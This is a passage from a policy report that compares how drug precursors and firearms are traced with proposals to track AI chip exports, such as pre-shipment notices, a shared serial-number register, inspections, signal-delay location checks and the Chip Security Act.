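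Under a notice system, a reply within fifteen working days would be soon enough, because the servers would still be in the builder's warehouse in Taiwan. It would be far too late for servers already waiting at an airport. Data centres generally order servers months ahead, and BIS already takes 62 days on average to process a licence application, so the notice would add little delay if the exporter's government sent it when the company applied for its licence.

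Under Article 12, a government with reason to believe that a shipment is destined for illegal drug production must also tell the other countries concerned as soon as possible, without waiting for a request. It must include what it knows about how the buyer paid. A rule like this would have helped Singapore when BIS was looking into Megaspeed.

### What the notices catch

PEN Online has a companion system, PEN Online Light, for chemicals that traffickers use but the convention doesn't cover. A third, the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS), is for reporting seizures and suspicious shipments. The figures in the table come from INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) and run to 1 November 2024.

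| | PEN Online | PEN Online Light | PICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Notices for controlled precursors | Voluntary notices for other chemicals | Reports of seizures and suspicious shipments |
| Users | 169 countries and territories with access, 145 of them active | 42 governments | More than 700 people in 130 countries and territories |
| Traffic | About 34,400 notices in a year | Almost 1,700 notices since October 2022 | More than 500 incidents in a year |
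| Share of notices with an objection | 8% | About 13% | Not applicable |

An objection rate of 8% is about 2,750 shipments a year. Most of those objections were administrative, and the exporting countries later released most of the shipments. In a typical case, Kenya objected in May 2024 to 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine from India because the importer had no permit, and Indian authorities began investigating. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of how many diversions the system stops.

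The clearest success came in March 2025, when authorities used PEN Online to stop three tons of a chemical used to make fentanyl. Traffickers could have turned it into 1.4 to 3.3 tons of the drug, according to Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal doses* (2026). The headline's figure is a theoretical maximum, but the shipment was clearly large. The chemical had come under international control only in December 2024, according to INCB's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe* (2026). Once a notice system is running, governments can evidently add a new item and catch a shipment of it within about three months. This would be useful for chips, because Nvidia releases new models often.

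Customs codes take much longer to change. INCB asked the World Customs Organization for separate codes for the chemicals added in December 2024, but the next edition of the international code list isn't due until 2028. Until then, each country decides whether to create its own temporary code. A common code for AI servers could take as long, so a chip notice should probably identify the model by name from the start.

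The weakest part of PEN Online is how importing countries respond to notices. Countries have sent about 500,000 notices since 2006, and officials in the importing countries have opened 85% of them, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). About 75,000 have therefore gone unread. Under the EU rule, an exporting country can treat an unread notice like an approved one. INCB is most concerned about Africa, where some registered authorities rarely or never look at their notices. There seems to be no public figure for how long replies take.

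A case from January 2024 shows how a shipment can get through even when the importing country objects in time. France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Both companies involved appeared to be new to the trade, and Libya had no legitimate need for either chemical in raw form. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected within the time France had allowed. By then the French authorities had received an email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, saying that the shipment was legitimate. They released it before they saw the objection.

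The chemicals never reached Libya, and there is no record of them leaving the EU. INCB believes somebody diverted them inside the EU. PEN Online doesn't follow shipments between member states because they don't count as international trade. A notice system for chips would also miss a server sold by one company in Johor to another.

French officials could have avoided the mistake by accepting confirmation only through PEN Online, which is open only to national authorities. A chip system would need the same rule. Requiring explicit approval for large shipments would also be safer than treating silence as consent, although a slow ministry could then hold up lawful deliveries.

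### Checking whether the buyer needs the goods

Governments send INCB estimates of how much of certain precursors they legitimately need each year, which helps exporting countries spot unusual orders. By November 2024, 185 governments had provided at least one estimate. If a country says it needs two tons of ephedrine but export notices total five tons, INCB can ask the country to explain.

The check depends on accurate estimates, but more than 45 countries and territories have let theirs go out of date, some by more than ten years. Criminals can also inflate the estimates by setting up a company that appears to need the chemical. Romania's stated need for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight tons in 2022. It fell to zero after police in four countries broke up a group that had used a Romanian company to supply medicines from which methamphetamine makers could easily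 extract the ingredients.

Demand for AI servers may be easier to verify because they use so much electricity. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a data centre with 10 megawatts available for its servers can run about 1,000 of them. If notices show 2,500 bound for that site, the operator should be able to explain where the rest will go. Malaysian officials could get the power figure from the electricity supplier instead of the operator. The check wouldn't catch a company that installs 900 servers and later sells 200 of them, but it would make it harder for a front company with a small office to order hundreds.

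### Reporting incidents through PICS

PICS covers chemicals that someone has already seized or found suspicious. When customs officers find a drum of mislabelled chemicals at an airport, they can record the substance, quantity, route and companies involved. Officials in other countries can see the report at once and look for the same companies or methods in their own cases. They can then trace the seizure back to the supplier.

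The United Nations (2025) credits PICS with keeping almost 2,600 tons of precursor chemicals from traffickers in 2024, along with another 500,000 litres and 90,000 tablets. Traffickers may have replaced some of these from other sources.

Malaysian customs could have used a system like this for the 30 servers it found at Kuala Lumpur airport. If an officer had entered the air waybill, company names and serial numbers on 15 October 2026, investigators in Singapore, Taiwan and Washington could have searched their records the next day instead of waiting 13 days for the public announcement. Customs also wouldn't have had to guess which foreign agency might recognise the names.

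PICS has users in 325 agencies, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can see a report. A chip version would be safer with one or two agencies per country and an option to hide a company's name until another user enters the same name. Malaysia would probably insist on safeguards like these to protect its companies' access to loans.

Of the 147 chemicals in PICS reports for the year to November 2024, only 18 were under international control. Traffickers adapt to controls by designing close relatives of banned precursors that aren't on any list but are easy to convert, and they increasingly do so. Smugglers can't design an unlisted substitute for an Nvidia chip, so a list of controlled chips should remain effective for longer. Chinese companies can still respond by using domestic chips or renting computing power abroad. Smuggling would then fall, but their computing power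 would not fall as much.

### From a serial number to the first buyer

PEN Online follows goods before they go missing, whereas firearms tracing starts after police have found the gun. The largest firearms tracing system is eTrace, an online service of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the US agency that regulates the gun trade. Police in the United States and dozens of other countries use it.

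When police in Mexico find a pistol at a crime scene, an officer can enter its maker, model, calibre and serial number in eTrace, along with the importer's name if it is stamped on the gun. ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia then asks the manufacturer where it sent the pistol, or looks this up directly if the company has given the centre electronic access. The manufacturer names a wholesaler, the wholesaler names a shop, and the shop finds the form the buyer filled in. The centre then sends the buyer's name to the police in Mexico.

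Each of these companies must by law keep records and answer ATF within 24 hours. When a shop closes, its owner must send its records to the tracing centre, which now has more than 900 million. Federal law forbids ATF from turning these records into a searchable register of gun owners, so employees often have to look through scanned forms page by page.

ATF says that it completes urgent traces within 24 hours, while routine ones generally take one to two weeks. Its tracing centre meets these times while handling more than 600,000 requests a year. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in July 2024, ATF reportedly took only about half an hour to trace the rifle to the gunman's father, using the records of a shop that had closed.

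ATF identified a buyer for about 77% of the guns that police recovered and traced in the United States between 2017 and 2021. Some of the other traces failed because the officer had copied the serial number incorrectly, entered the importer as the maker or left out part of the description. Others failed because criminals had filed off the serial number or shops had lost their records. Guns made before 1968 may have no serial number, because federal law did not require one on every new firearm until that year.

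Tracing is less successful when the gun has crossed a border. The Government Accountability Office examined about 105,000 guns that Mexican authorities seized and submitted for tracing between 2009 and 2014. About 70% came from the United States, but ATF couldn't establish even the country of origin for more than a tenth.

A successful trace also usually ends with the first retail buyer. In much of the United States, that person can sell the gun privately without keeping a record. Of the guns traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021, 54% turned up more than three years after the sale, by which time they could have changed hands several times. Detectives have to find the later owners through interviews.

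A trace can be useful even if it doesn't lead to the criminal. When guns from one shop keep turning up at crime scenes soon after their sale, ATF has reason to inspect the shop. BIS could look for the same pattern among server resellers. A dishonest customer might account for a single rack found in Shanghai, but five racks from the same reseller within a year would suggest that the reseller was involved or wasn't checking its buyers.

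Congress restricts what ATF may do with trace results. Foreign police can receive them only for a criminal investigation or prosecution, and courts generally can't admit them in civil lawsuits. If governments put a similar restriction on chip traces, BIS could pass the results to prosecutors but might not be able to use them to blacklist a reseller. Malaysia might want this restriction, but the United States would probably resist it.

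### Tracing guns between countries

eTrace works best for guns that were made in the United States or lawfully imported there. For others, police can use iARMS (Illicit Arms Records and Tracing Management System), a database run by INTERPOL, the international police organisation. It contains more than a million records of lost, stolen and trafficked guns, and police can also use it to send trace requests to each other.

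If Belgian police find a Turkish-made pistol, they first check whether another country has reported it stolen. If not, they send a request to Turkey, and Turkish police ask the manufacturer where the pistol went. If the manufacturer says it exported the pistol to Bulgaria in 2016, the Belgians have to send a new request to Bulgaria, and perhaps another to the next country. INTERPOL carries the messages but doesn't hold the sales records, so the trace can stop at any country that fails to answer.

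In the International Tracing Instrument, a 2005 UN agreement, governments agreed to put unique marks on small arms, keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, and respond to trace requests. But the agreement isn't legally binding and sets no fixed deadline for responses. INTERPOL doesn't appear to publish an average response time or success rate for iARMS traces, so the performance of iARMS is much harder to judge than that of eTrace.

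ATF traces are fast because one agency has legal power over every company from the manufacturer to the shop. In the Gigabyte case, the manufacturer traced the serial numbers to its Malaysian customer in three days because it only had to search its own records. Tracing chips beyond that customer requires a separate request for each country, as in an iARMS trace.

### How AI chips compare

| | Drug precursors | Firearms | AI chips |
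|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Chemical companies in many countries | More than a thousand companies worldwide | One dominant designer and a small number of large server builders |
| Unique marks | None on the chemical itself | Serial number stamped on the gun | Serial numbers on servers and their components |
| Resale | Mostly between companies under government supervision | Licensed dealers, then private owners | Distributors, resellers and data centres |
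| Duty to keep records | At least two years for imports and exports | Strict for American dealers, with few duties for private sellers | No general duty to log serial numbers |
| Legal agreement | Treaty with 191 states and the EU | A UN treaty with incomplete membership and a non-binding agreement | American rules with partial support elsewhere |

Judging by the first two rows of the table, AI chips are the easiest of these goods to trace. An investigator who finds a restricted server usually knows at once that Nvidia designed the chips, and a few companies build most of the servers. A server also keeps its serial numbers unless somebody removes or alters them, whereas chemicals poured into a new drum are separated from their identifying labels. A register could make the serial numbers much more useful.

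Servers are resold between companies, which normally keep invoices for tax and accounting, so a resale is more likely to leave a record than a private gun sale. But nobody licenses server resellers as ATF licenses gun shops, and a small trading company in Johor has no duty to answer BIS within a day. Malaysia could create such a duty by law. Alternatively, Nvidia and the server builders could write it into their sales contracts and stop supplying resellers that don't comply, though a contract with the first reseller wouldn't bind later buyers.

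The largest gap is in legal agreement. China and the United States both belong to the task force that steers INCB's operations against precursor trafficking, because both regard the trade as a crime. Even so, China seems to use its precursor controls in diplomacy. In November 2025, after presidents Xi and Trump met, it announced that exports of 13 chemicals to North America would require permits, and by September 2026 it had extended the list to 18. The latest addition came just before another meeting between the two, according to the Associated Press's *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

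A treaty also doesn't guarantee that governments will do what they promised. Only 81 of the 191 states in the 1988 convention sent INCB their required annual report on precursors by the June 2024 deadline. Political agreement on drug control is weakening too. INCB (2026) reports that the UN drug commission had always adopted resolutions by consensus until 2024, when it voted on two. In 2025 members demanded a vote on every draft. Negotiators starting from nothing on AI chips, with China opposed, would be unlikely to get a comparable treaty.

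China's opposition would also weaken the notices. PEN Online works because the importing country normally wants to keep illegal shipments out. Malaysia may want to stop a suspicious shipment from Taiwan, since it is trying to show Washington that it can control its imports. But if Malaysia sent Hong Kong a notice about servers leaving Kuala Lumpur, Hong Kong would have little reason to object on behalf of American law. Notices about re-exports would therefore have to go to the country that first exported the servers, and probably to BIS as well. The original exporting country could check whether its customer had promised to keep the servers in Malaysia.

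Such a system could start with Taiwan and Malaysia alone. Malaysia would learn from each notice who was importing AI servers, which is the information it asked the United States for in December 2026. The workload would be manageable. Taiwan sent Malaysia $1.87 billion of computer systems in March 2025. Even if all of them had been AI servers at $300,000 each, that would have been about 6,200 machines, or 155 shipments of 40. At that rate Taiwan would send fewer than 2,000 notices a year, about a twentieth of the traffic on PEN Online.

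Taiwan and Malaysia would probably have to run the system themselves, because Taiwan belongs to neither the UN nor INTERPOL. A system run by either organisation could easily leave out Taiwan, where many of the servers are first shipped from. The two could instead use a secure link between their customs or licensing agencies and let Singapore and the United States join later.

Notices would not catch falsely described cargo, such as the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur airport. Malaysia's own advance-notice rule has the same weakness. But if Malaysia had notices for all lawful imports, it would know which companies had received servers, and inspectors could ask those companies to show that they still had them.

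## A shared register of chips and checks on their location

A notice sent before shipment names the first importer and goes out of date as soon as that company resells the servers. A register would also record later sales, so a customs officer who found a server at an airport could look up who was supposed to have it. Nobody appears to run a shared register of AI chips yet. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create one, mainly to pick chips at random and ask their owners to present them for inspection. Customs services could use the same records if governments gave them access.

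### What an entry would hold

| Field | Example | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers | Eight numbers, one for each GPU | Nvidia, then the server builder |
| Server serial number | The number on the chassis | The server builder |
| Owner | A data centre company in Johor, and its parent company | The seller, with the buyer's confirmation |
| Site | The address of the building | The owner |
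| Transfer date | 3 March 2027 | The seller and the buyer |
| Licence | The BIS licence number and any Malaysian permit | The exporter |
| Status | In stock, in transit, installed, under repair, missing or retired | Whoever holds the server |

Each entry should include the parent company, because an American licence can depend on it. It should omit prices, because investigators rarely need them to find a server and competitors would want to see them. The register should also keep old entries when it adds new ones, since investigators will want to know who had a server previously.

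It would make sense to start with new chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can track new production far more easily than chips already sold, and that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that tracking relies on. Leaving out old chips would matter less each year. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found, chips sold in a register's first two years would make up about 84% of all AI computing power sold by then.

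### From the first sale to the scrapyard

Suppose a builder in Taiwan makes 40 eight-GPU servers for a data centre in Johor. Before the servers leave the factory, the builder enters the serial numbers of all 40 servers and their 320 chips in the register. Nvidia has already entered the chips it sold to the builder. If Nvidia supplied 330 chips for this order, the register should show the other ten in the builder's stock, and somebody can ask about them before anything leaves Taiwan.

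When the data centre sells a server, it records the buyer and the new site in the register, and the buyer confirms the transfer after scanning the machine on arrival. The seller remains responsible until then, so it has a reason to pursue a buyer who doesn't reply. If the seller never records the sale, the register still names the seller, who will have to explain the discrepancy when the server turns up elsewhere. Two companies working together can still confirm a false transfer.

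A customs officer who finds a server in a crate needs very little information to decide whether to hold it. A query to the register could show that the server's entry matches the shipping papers, that it conflicts with them (for example, by listing the server as running in Johor), or that there is no entry. Investigators could ask for the owner's name afterwards. An automatic reply would take seconds, fast enough to stop the shipment before its flight leaves, but the officer must first have a reason to open the crate. A missing entry is also hard to interpret while older chips remain unregistered.

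The register should send an alert when the same number appears in two places, when an owner misses a yearly confirmation, or when customs scans a server that is listed as installed. The alert should go to customs in the country where the server was last seen and to the agency that licensed the sale. Many early alerts will probably come from typing errors, so officials should question the owner before blacklisting anyone.

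When the owner retires a chip, the maker or a recycler confirms that it has received or destroyed the chip. Without that confirmation, a company could claim to have scrapped any chip that went missing. The chip's number stays in the register, which sends an alert if the chip reappears.

### Repairs and rebuilt servers

A server keeps its chassis number even when the chips inside it change. When a GPU fails, a technician puts in a spare and sends the faulty one back to the maker, which may repair it and ship it to another customer. A register that treated each server's original eight chips as a permanent set would then be wrong about two servers. Larger rebuilds cause more confusion. For example, the owner of one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks can sell its 18 four-GPU trays separately.

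Each chip therefore needs its own entry, with a dated link to the server it is in. The entry might show that a chip was in one server from March 2027 to January 2028 and has been in another since.

The extra paperwork looks manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the owners of a million registered chips would report about 4,500 replacements a year, or 12 a day. This centre may not be typical, and chips that train models around the clock may fail more often, but software could handle ten times as many reports.

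Customs officers can read the label on a chassis in seconds, but to read the chip numbers they generally have to open the server or switch it on. They can use the label to find the register entry, but it doesn't prove that the right chips are inside, and people can forge labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching on some of the chips to verify their identity with a built-in cryptographic key.

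### Who would run it

| | Exporting state runs it | Makers answer queries | Linked national registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees what | BIS sees every owner and site, and foreign customs services get short replies | Each company sees its own customers, and the officer who asks gets a buyer's name | Each government sees the hardware in its country, and others get agreed replies |
| Who pays | The US government, though companies enter the data | Makers, who would probably raise prices slightly | Each government, perhaps with American help |
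| Who corrects errors | BIS | The company that made the entry | The agency in the country where the server is |
| What a transit state gains | Quick answers and perhaps easier licences | Importers' names without having to ask Washington | Its own list of importers, and control over what it shares |

BIS could make registration a condition of its licences. That would now cover many servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, and a single database would make it easy to spot a serial number that appears in two countries. Avellar and Grunewald would like to include re-exports from third countries but doubt that every re-exporter and government would cooperate. If a Malaysian company's entry were wrong, the company would also have to persuade a foreign agency to correct it, possibly while customs held its servers.

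Washington could offer Malaysia better access to chips in return. The findings section of the bill text in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) says that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and more streamlined shipments to partner countries. But the findings don't oblige BIS to approve anything faster, so Malaysia would be wise to get a firmer promise before handing over its companies' records.

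Nvidia and the server builders could instead keep their own records and answer requests from investigators, much as gun makers do when American police trace a weapon. An officer would enter a serial number in a shared portal, and each company in turn would say where it sent the server. This option could start soonest because most of the records already exist.

The makers would need a strict deadline, since even the three days Gigabyte took to trace its rack would be too slow at an airport. Tracing would also stop at the last company required to answer, often the first buyer. Makers also have a commercial reason not to scrutinize good customers, so an outsider would have to check their answers.

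Under the linked design, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan would each keep a register of the servers on their territory. When a server moved, the country it left would close its entry and note which country had the new one. A Singapore officer could look up one server in Malaysia's register without seeing the rest of the list. The countries could check for duplicate numbers by comparing disguised codes, as European FIUs do with names.

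Malaysia would get the list of importers it asked Washington for, and could use it to enforce its own permit rule. But two registers might disagree about the same server. The safest response would be to keep both entries and mark the server as disputed until the two agencies agreed, so that neither could quietly erase the other's record. A chip's record would also end once it entered a jurisdiction that didn't take part, and Hong Kong and mainland China probably wouldn't.

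The linked design suits transit states best, but it would take the longest to negotiate. In the meantime, chipmakers could answer questions about first sales, and their records could later provide the first entries in each national register.

### Checking the entries against the hardware

Companies will sometimes enter false information, so somebody has to look at the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate five ways of doing this.

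| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
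| Location by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

"High" means that state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smuggling brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. The ratings are the authors' judgement and don't come from tests. The rating for on-site inspection seems too high given the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that dummy servers were used and that a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Inspectors should therefore check people's credentials in advance and make sure the machines work.

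Inspecting by video reduces how much auditors need to travel. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed. In a walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go, which racks to open and what code to hold up to the lens. These unpredictable instructions make it harder, but not impossible, to substitute a recording or AI-generated video, so video is better treated as a supplement to visits.

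An owner who gets a random return request would have to send the chip to the American embassy by an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which would make it harder to hide where the parcel came from. BIS could lend the owner a spare chip in the meantime. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped label or a replica, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

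A small random sample can reveal a large diversion. Suppose a data centre has registered 1,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. If BIS asks it to account for 20 chosen at random, the chance that it still has all 20 is about 0.9^20, or 12%, so BIS would detect the diversion 88% of the time. If the data centre had sold only ten chips, the same request would detect it about 18% of the time. The same odds apply to an inspector who checks 20 randomly chosen chips on site.

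BIS has too few officers to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, who could inspect sites, direct video walkthroughs and review how exporters vet their customers. No accreditation system exists yet. If data centres chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS or the host government should assign them and repeat some of their checks. Malaysia might also accept a local firm approved by both governments more readily than a visiting American officer.

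All of these checks start from a list of declared chips, so they can miss chips that were never declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had a similar problem in Iraq, where its focus on individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect a secret weapons programme before the 1990s. An inspector could confirm every entry for a site in Johor and still miss an unregistered warehouse nearby. Customs data, bank reports and informants would still be needed to find undeclared chips.

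### Location by signal delay

A chip that is switched on and connected to a network can help prove where it is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time taken limits how far away it can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

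Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in China's nearest province, Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious investigator would allow 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

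A slow answer proves much less, because indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own processing all add time. If a chip takes 60 milliseconds to answer the Singapore landmark, it might be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, or it might be in Johor with a bad connection. Measurements from several landmarks help, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance its response time allows from each of them.

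The method works badly near borders. China begins about 140 km from Hanoi, so a landmark in Hanoi could rule out China only if the chip responded in less than about 1.4 milliseconds. The chip's processing alone might take much of that time. Signal delay also can't distinguish neighbouring buildings, so it won't reveal that a data centre has sold its servers to the company next door. It doesn't show who is using a chip over the internet, either.

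Chips in storage don't respond to location checks. With a register, investigators could tell when a missing response was suspicious, because only chips listed as installed would be expected to respond. The register would need to limit how long a chip could stay in stock without an inspection, or smugglers would leave diverted chips listed as in stock.

The measurements also depend on secure equipment. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary could manipulate the delays or take control of a landmark. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the chip's secret key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. More landmarks and better protection for the keys would reduce these risks. The "high" rating therefore seems reasonable only for running chips whose keys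 remain secret.

### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers can use to monitor their chips across several data centres. It could also indicate which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing location checks based on communication delays between a chip and the company's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. Engineers had already built a basic prototype of the method for the older H100.

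The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to adopt it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The software can also track chips for US government audits. The requirement could cover many of the large data centres in Malaysia, but small resellers aren't neoclouds, and smugglers have no reason to install the software on servers they are about to send to Shenzhen.

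The requirement would be most useful if Nvidia reported chips that stopped responding to location checks. Giving the host government the same alerts would also help, because Malaysian customs can act on them at the airport and BIS can't.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, said that Nvidia's representatives told him about tracking chips, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, was less confident in public, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster supports the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, but the company's later decision to make its software compulsory for some customers supports his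 account.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in early December 2026, would require some form of location check. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 the following March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from the Office of Senator Banks.

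On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing.

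The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, reliably show whether a chip has been diverted. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits or inventories would count, and that Commerce would choose among the options. An earlier version from the House Rules Committee (2025) specifically required a mechanism that permits location verification. The newer wording lets Commerce start with audits if delay measurements prove unreliable, but it also allows the department to choose a weak mechanism.

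Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that the deadlines are too long and that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a company could prepare for them. Both points are sensible, and Commerce could address them in its regulations by acting before the year is up and requiring random samples.

A shared register would be compatible with the Act, but Commerce could meet the requirement without building one. Malaysia or Singapore would presumably need a separate agreement to see the results of any American checks.

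### Objections about security, cost and sovereignty

A register of where the world's most valuable chips are would attract thieves and foreign intelligence agencies. Keeping the records in several places would limit the damage from one breach, and most officers could do their work without seeing an exact address. The register should log every search so that auditors can catch an official who looks up a company's customers for a friend at a competing firm.

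Chip owners may also worry that a location function could let a foreign government into their systems or switch off their hardware. A delay check requires neither, because the chip only has to answer a signed message, and Scher and Thiergart note that the method can reveal only the chip's general location. Foster's next proposal is harder to defend because it would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which somebody would verify before the chip could connect. A buyer in Malaysia could reasonably see that as a way for the United States to disable its chips.

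Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the delay checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the necessary changes to the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about the price of 42 eight-GPU servers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031.

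That estimate doesn't include the full cost to industry. The budget office expects companies that need no licence to spend less than $214 million a year answering Commerce's requests for information, but it doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate under the relevant law. Inspections and return requests would cost more per chip than delay checks, so it makes sense to save them for suspicious cases and small random samples.

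Some industry groups fear that tracking would put off foreign buyers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which other companies strongly disputed this. The bill's supporters argue that tracking would let American companies sell to Malaysia and Indonesia without worrying that the chips would go on to China. They may be right about buyers who would otherwise be refused a licence, but buyers who can already get chips without tracking gain less.

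Sovereignty is the most serious objection, because the United States would monitor equipment that foreign companies own in foreign buildings. Beijing has denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Malaysia has a less hostile reason for concern, since an American register would hold information about Malaysian companies that the Malaysian government lacks. National registers would largely solve that problem, and delay checks would reduce the need for American officers to enter buildings.

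Some governments will still refuse to register chips at military sites, as Barnett warns. They could declare the number of chips sent to these sites without giving addresses, and the exporting country could limit how many it licensed for the sites. Investigators would then know how many chips they couldn't check, though they would have to rely on the government's assurance that the chips were still there.

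## One diverted shipment traced through each design

A customs officer could get an answer from a register in seconds, while a legal assistance request usually takes weeks or months. This section compares all the designs on the same hypothetical route, in which a batch of servers passes through three countries on its way to China.

In January 2027, a builder in California ships 40 eight-GPU servers, worth $12 million, to a data centre company in Singapore. That company sells them to a trading firm in Malaysia, which sells them to a firm in Thailand, which has a buyer in Shenzhen. BIS licensed the first of these four hops. The next two needed American licences under the November rule, and the sale to Shenzhen needed one too, but none of the three sellers applied.

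The example assumes that normal trade has resumed. Nvidia reportedly told server builders in late November 2026 to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*, 2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

On a Monday, an informant tells BIS that the servers never reached the Singapore data centre. They are already at Bangkok airport, booked on Wednesday's flight. The deadlines are therefore two days until the flight, 28 days until installation (a guess), and 274 days until the batch loses half its value, measured as a share of quarterly chip sales.

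### The delay model

BIS can find the Singapore buyer in the American export filing. It then needs three foreign answers. Singapore has to say who bought the servers next, Malaysia has to say the same, and Thailand has to name the recipient in Shenzhen. If BIS has to wait for each answer before it knows whom to ask next, the delays add up:

total time = sum over all requests of (preparation + reply + consent)

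Consent here means permission to pass the answer on. BIS needs it because its question to Malaysia would repeat what Singapore told it. If BIS can ask all three countries on the same day, only the slowest one matters:

total time = the longest single (preparation + reply + consent)

The chance of completing the chain is the product of the reply rates. If each of four requests has an 80% chance of an answer, the chance of completing the chain is about 41%. BIS needs only three answers because it already has the American record, which raises the chance to 51%. For a 90% chance, it would need each country to answer about 96.5% of the time.

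This calculation treats the three replies as independent. If the same things make all three governments more or less willing to help, the chance that all of them answer is somewhat higher than the product of their individual chances.

| Design | Preparation (days) | Reply (days) | Consent (days) | One after another (days) | All at once (days) | Chance of a complete chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
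| MLA | 14 | 70 | 0 | 252 | 84 | 21% |
| FIU, ordinary request | 2 | 42 | 3 | 141 | 47 | 64% |
| FIU, urgent request | 2 | 7 | 3 | 36 | 12 | 64% |
| Customs, written request | 1 | 9 | 3 | 39 | 13 | 59% |
| Customs, telephone call | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 59% |
| Automatic exchange of declarations | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not needed | 1 | 51% |
| Notice before shipment | 0 | 21, before the goods leave | 0 | Not needed | 21 | 61% |
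| Register query | 0 | Seconds | 0 | Not needed | Seconds | 90%, for one answer |

All the preparation and consent times are assumptions. The reply times and rates come from published figures where any exist, often for only one country.

For MLA, the table applies Singapore's ten-week average for complex requests to all three countries. The reply rate is 59%, the share of requests from 2020 that Singapore has executed. Excluding requests that the other country withdrew or stopped answering questions about raises the reply rate to 87.5% and the chance of a complete chain from 21% to 67%. A careful prosecutor should therefore do much better than 21%.

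The ten-week average may also be too optimistic. According to a paper on Singapore published by UNAFEI, a crime prevention institute affiliated with the UN, Singapore took an average of 9 months from receipt to reply in 2013 and 8.3 months in 2014. Requests that needed a court order took up to four months once Singapore had enough information, so roughly half the time may have gone to getting it. At 8.3 months per reply, the three requests would take more than two years.

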